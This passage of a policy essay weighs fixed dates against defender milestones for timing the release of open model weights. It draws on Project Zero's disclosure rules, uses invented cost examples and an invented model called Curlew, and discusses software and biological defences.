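The closest established practice is in software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the vendor ships a fix within that time, the team waits a further 30 days so that users can install it (Willis, 2025). A flaw fixed on day 40 is therefore published around day 70. The team still works this way. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with deadlines on January 28, 2027.

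*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, makes the economic case for such a deadline. In their model, a planner acting in the public interest decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor usually takes longer than is best for society, so the planner shortens the secret period to get the patch out sooner.

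An invented example shows why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited. Suppose a vendor needs at least 60 days to write a patch. Finishing in 60 days costs $100,000, and each extra day, up to day 180, saves $500. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know about it do $1,000 of damage a day. If the flaw is public and unpatched, the damage is $10,000 a day. The vendor pays for a tenth of the damage, and its customers pay for the rest.

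| Deadline | Patch ships | Damage from attacks | Cost of patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate disclosure | Day 60 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $90,000 | $85,000 | $175,000 |
| None | Day 180 | $180,000 | $40,000 | $220,000 |

Before the deadline, each extra day of delay saves the vendor $500 and costs it $100, so it waits. After the deadline, each day would cost it $1,000, so it releases the patch before then if it can. Immediate disclosure makes the vendor hurry but leaves customers exposed for the 60 days when no patch can exist. With no deadline, the vendor saves money by delaying the patch while its customers remain exposed.

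Arora and colleagues also find that a longer secret period doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature, the planner should shorten the period further, because the vendor has less power to make users wait.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A disclosure deadline works on a vendor because the vendor can fix the flaw itself and suffers if it doesn't. A release date for weights might hurry defenders in the same way, but it applies to thousands of organisations that had no part in making the model. Many of them can't write a patch and may not have heard of the model. An AI developer choosing its own release date also stands to gain or lose a good deal of money, whereas Google has little to gain from its choice of date when it sets a deadline for Apple.

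Unlike a single software flaw, the risks from a model can't be closed for good with one patch. People can use a model to search any software for flaws, including programs nobody has written yet, and perhaps for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of. Society would be preparing for an open-ended list of threats, so it isn't clear what would count as "fixed".

Even in software, a fix often takes more than one vendor and one patch. Willis, quoted in The Record, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has finished a fix but the companies that build on its code haven't yet put it into their own products. Project Zero now tries to shorten this gap by announcing early which vendor has received a report, which product it affects and when the deadline expires.

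AI is also making the 90-day rule less reliable. Landolt and colleagues explain that the rule depends on attackers not already knowing about the flaw, on the vendor patching it before they find it, and on users installing the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. Capable models help attackers find the same flaws cheaply, and the time needed to build an exploit from a patch has dropped from days or weeks to hours. A developer that waits 90 days before releasing its weights because of this rule would be relying on a number whose original justification is weakening.

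### The case for a date

Dates are still useful because everyone can plan around them. If the defenders in Project Glasswing had known that GLM-5.3's weights were due on August 28, a software company could have allowed nine weeks for installation and told its engineers to ship by late June.

A date is also easy to check, because anyone can see whether the weights are online without access to confidential patch records. That is why xAI's promise about Grok 3 is so obviously overdue. And if the developer keeps its word, a delay with a fixed end date can't become a permanent ban, which matters to people who suspect that companies use safety as an excuse to keep a profitable model to themselves.

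A fixed date can arrive before defenders have put any protections in place. In Commey's extreme case of slow defenders and fast attackers, a one-year window works only 11% of the time, yet the developer could truthfully advertise a year's head start. Commey argues that unless someone records which protections people put in place, a head start looks the same as privileged access that protected nobody.

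A deadline also helps with only some causes of delay. It may work on a company that is putting off a repair to save money, but it won't make a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings finish sooner. Bernardi and colleagues describe other obstacles, such as people not understanding the threat, organisations lacking money or technical skill, and countries failing to coordinate. They point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

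### The case for milestones

A milestone trigger shortens the wait when defenders are quick and lengthens it when they are slow, as a safety delay should. It also gives the developer a reason to help. If a company can't publish its weights until open-source maintainers have shipped their patches, it may pay engineers to work on those patches, whereas with a fixed date it can publish whether it helps or not.

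But milestones are easy to write too vaguely. A developer that makes the final decision will be tempted to interpret one like "critical infrastructure is protected" in its own favour. Commey notes that a closed model brings in subscriptions, usage data and control over the market whether or not keeping it closed improves security. A company earning money this way could keep deciding that defences aren't ready. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard is just as likely to be biased towards releasing it too early, because other people would bear most of the harm from misuse.

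Milestones may also put less pressure on defenders to finish. If the weights stay private until everyone has finished, a vendor that finishes late is less exposed than it would be under a fixed date. Arora and colleagues' model suggests that a vendor protected by secrecy tends to take longer than it should. One careless company could then delay the release for everybody, including researchers and hospitals that need the weights.

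An outside judge would solve part of this problem. The safety institutes that Özcan and colleagues want to involve could check the evidence against definitions the developer published at the start. Another candidate is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026. It receives reports of flaws found with AI, verifies them, and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders, so it would already have some of the necessary records. But Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws.

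### A milestone list for hacking

Commey's general milestones might look like this for a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The thresholds are invented, and a real list would need testing against repair data.

| Milestone | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested and shipped | 90% of confirmed serious flaws that defenders found in the first 60 days | Vendors' and maintainers' release records |
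| Patches installed | 80% of machines running the affected software | Update counts and outside scans |
| Open-source maintainers covered | Model access and paid repair help offered to the 500 most widely used projects | A survey of the maintainers |
| Help for organisations without security staff | Patches installed at 80% of a named list of clinics, schools and water companies | Inspection of a random sample |

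The 60-day limit in the first row keeps the list of flaws covered by the rule from growing indefinitely. Defenders with a strong model keep finding flaws, so a rule that covered every flaw might never let the developer publish. Glasswing had this problem to some extent with open-source flaws. The share patched fell from about 17% in early September to 12% by November 2 because new reports came in faster than repairs.

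The limit could tempt a developer in a hurry to get to 90% by encouraging partners to search less or by rating awkward flaws as minor. An outside body should therefore set a minimum amount of searching and decide which flaws are serious. The last row is there because 80% of all machines could easily exclude the clinics and schools that the wait was partly meant to protect.

Patch installation would be hard to measure for some software. Vendors can count browser updates fairly well, but not updates to open-source code built into other companies' products. A rough count from an outside scan is still much better than assuming that people have installed every patch by a certain date.

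### Why biological milestones would take years

A software company can copy a finished patch to a million computers at almost no extra cost. Biological protection usually needs new laws, equipment and trained people in many places, and much of it has to work against a disease nobody has seen yet.

DNA-synthesis screening is probably one of the quicker measures. It means checking each order that a DNA manufacturer receives for dangerous sequences, and each customer for a legitimate purpose. For this to count as a finished defence, governments would have to agree on what to screen for and write the rules, every supplier would have to adopt them, and inspectors would have to test whether suppliers catch dangerous orders. Other countries would need similar rules, or a customer refused by one supplier could order from another abroad. Governments can also withdraw the rules. Toner cites the screening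 provisions in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

Vaccine capacity takes longer. A government has to pay for factories, staff them, get them approved and keep them ready between emergencies, and it needs a vaccine to make in them. The first COVID-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and manufacturers then needed many more months to supply most of the world. This was extraordinarily fast, but it was for one disease, with enormous public funding and years of earlier research to build on. Toner also suggests research towards a universal flu vaccine and drugs that act against many viruses, but nobody can promise when it will succeed.

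Simpler measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment, could be in place sooner, and a developer could reasonably make them early milestones. But a full list of biological defences might take five or ten years to complete, while open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months in 2026. If the lag in biology is similar, one developer withholding its own weights would not keep the ability from attackers until the list was complete.

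Toner proposes starting defensive work sooner. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of this kind. Governments can order masks or write screening rules without waiting for an open-weight model. But a closed period of a few months is a poor safeguard for a dangerous biological model. Its developer would do better to remove the dangerous material before training, or not publish the weights.

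### Combining dates and milestones

Project Zero's rule combines a fixed date with a milestone. Vendors have 90 days to finish a patch, and finishing it starts a 30-day period for users to install it. A developer could time the release of its weights in a similar way.

Curlew is an invented model that is very good at hacking but adds little to biological risk. Its developer gives selected defenders access on March 1 and announces the following rule, with numbers chosen to illustrate how the parts fit together.

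1. **Minimum wait:** The developer will not publish before June 1, even if defenders finish early. This gives outside testers time to look for dangers that aren't on the milestone list.
2. **Milestones:** After June 1, it will publish as soon as an outside body confirms that defenders have met the four milestones in the table above.
3. **Final date:** It will publish by March 1 of the following year even if they haven't, unless the outside body finds one of several dangers that the developer named at the start. In that case it will say plainly that it is withholding the weights, and won't promise them for later.
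4. **Review:** If anyone else publishes a possible substitute, the outside body will report within two weeks on whether to release Curlew early.

Without a review or a newly found danger, the length of the wait in months is

min(*F*, max(*L*, *R*)),

where *L* is the minimum wait, *R* is the time defenders take to meet the milestones and *F* is the final limit. For Curlew, *L* is 3 and *F* is 12. The table compares this rule with a fixed six-month wait and with milestones alone.

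| What happens | Six-month date | Milestones alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders finish on May 1 | September 1 | May 1 | June 1 |
| Defenders finish on November 1 | September 1 | November 1 | November 1 |
| Defenders never finish | September 1 | Never | March 1 |
| A rival publishes an equal model on August 1, before defenders finish | September 1 | When they finish, if ever | About August 15 |

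When defence is slow but still progressing, the combined rule gives defenders two months more than the fixed date does. When defence stalls, the developer eventually publishes even though many computers remain exposed, and attackers will benefit. That is a drawback of having a final date, but without one the slowest vendor would decide whether anyone ever gets the weights. A monthly public count would help because everyone could see by the autumn which projects were behind, and the developer or a government could send them money and engineers before March.

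The rival's release on August 1 ends the defenders' head start, so the developer should immediately let many more of them use Curlew on its servers, without waiting for the two-week review. The outside body then has to decide whether the new model is a substitute for Curlew. If it matches Curlew at hacking and runs on similar hardware, withholding Curlew until March would keep very little from attackers, and the developer can publish in mid-August. If the two models are equal only in general ability, as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were, the wait should continue. It should also continue if the rival's model needs 64 specialised chips and Curlew needs one, because publishing Curlew would make the same ability available to many more people.

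Commey would also reopen the decision for other reasons. A steep fall in the cost of running models could make an existing substitute affordable to more attackers. Evidence that people are removing safeguards would make a release with trained refusals look less safe. If the chosen defenders haven't deployed the protection they promised, the developer may need to choose different ones, since giving the same defenders more time might achieve nothing.

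At the lags measured in 2026, a rival would often publish before Curlew's final date, so the review clause would probably matter more than the twelve-month limit. The clause is also the easiest part to abuse, because a developer that wants to publish for commercial reasons could call almost any new model a substitute. Its competitors could then point to Curlew as a reason to release their own models. To prevent this, the developer should name on March 1 the tests on which a substitute has to match Curlew, before it knows which rival model it will be comparing.
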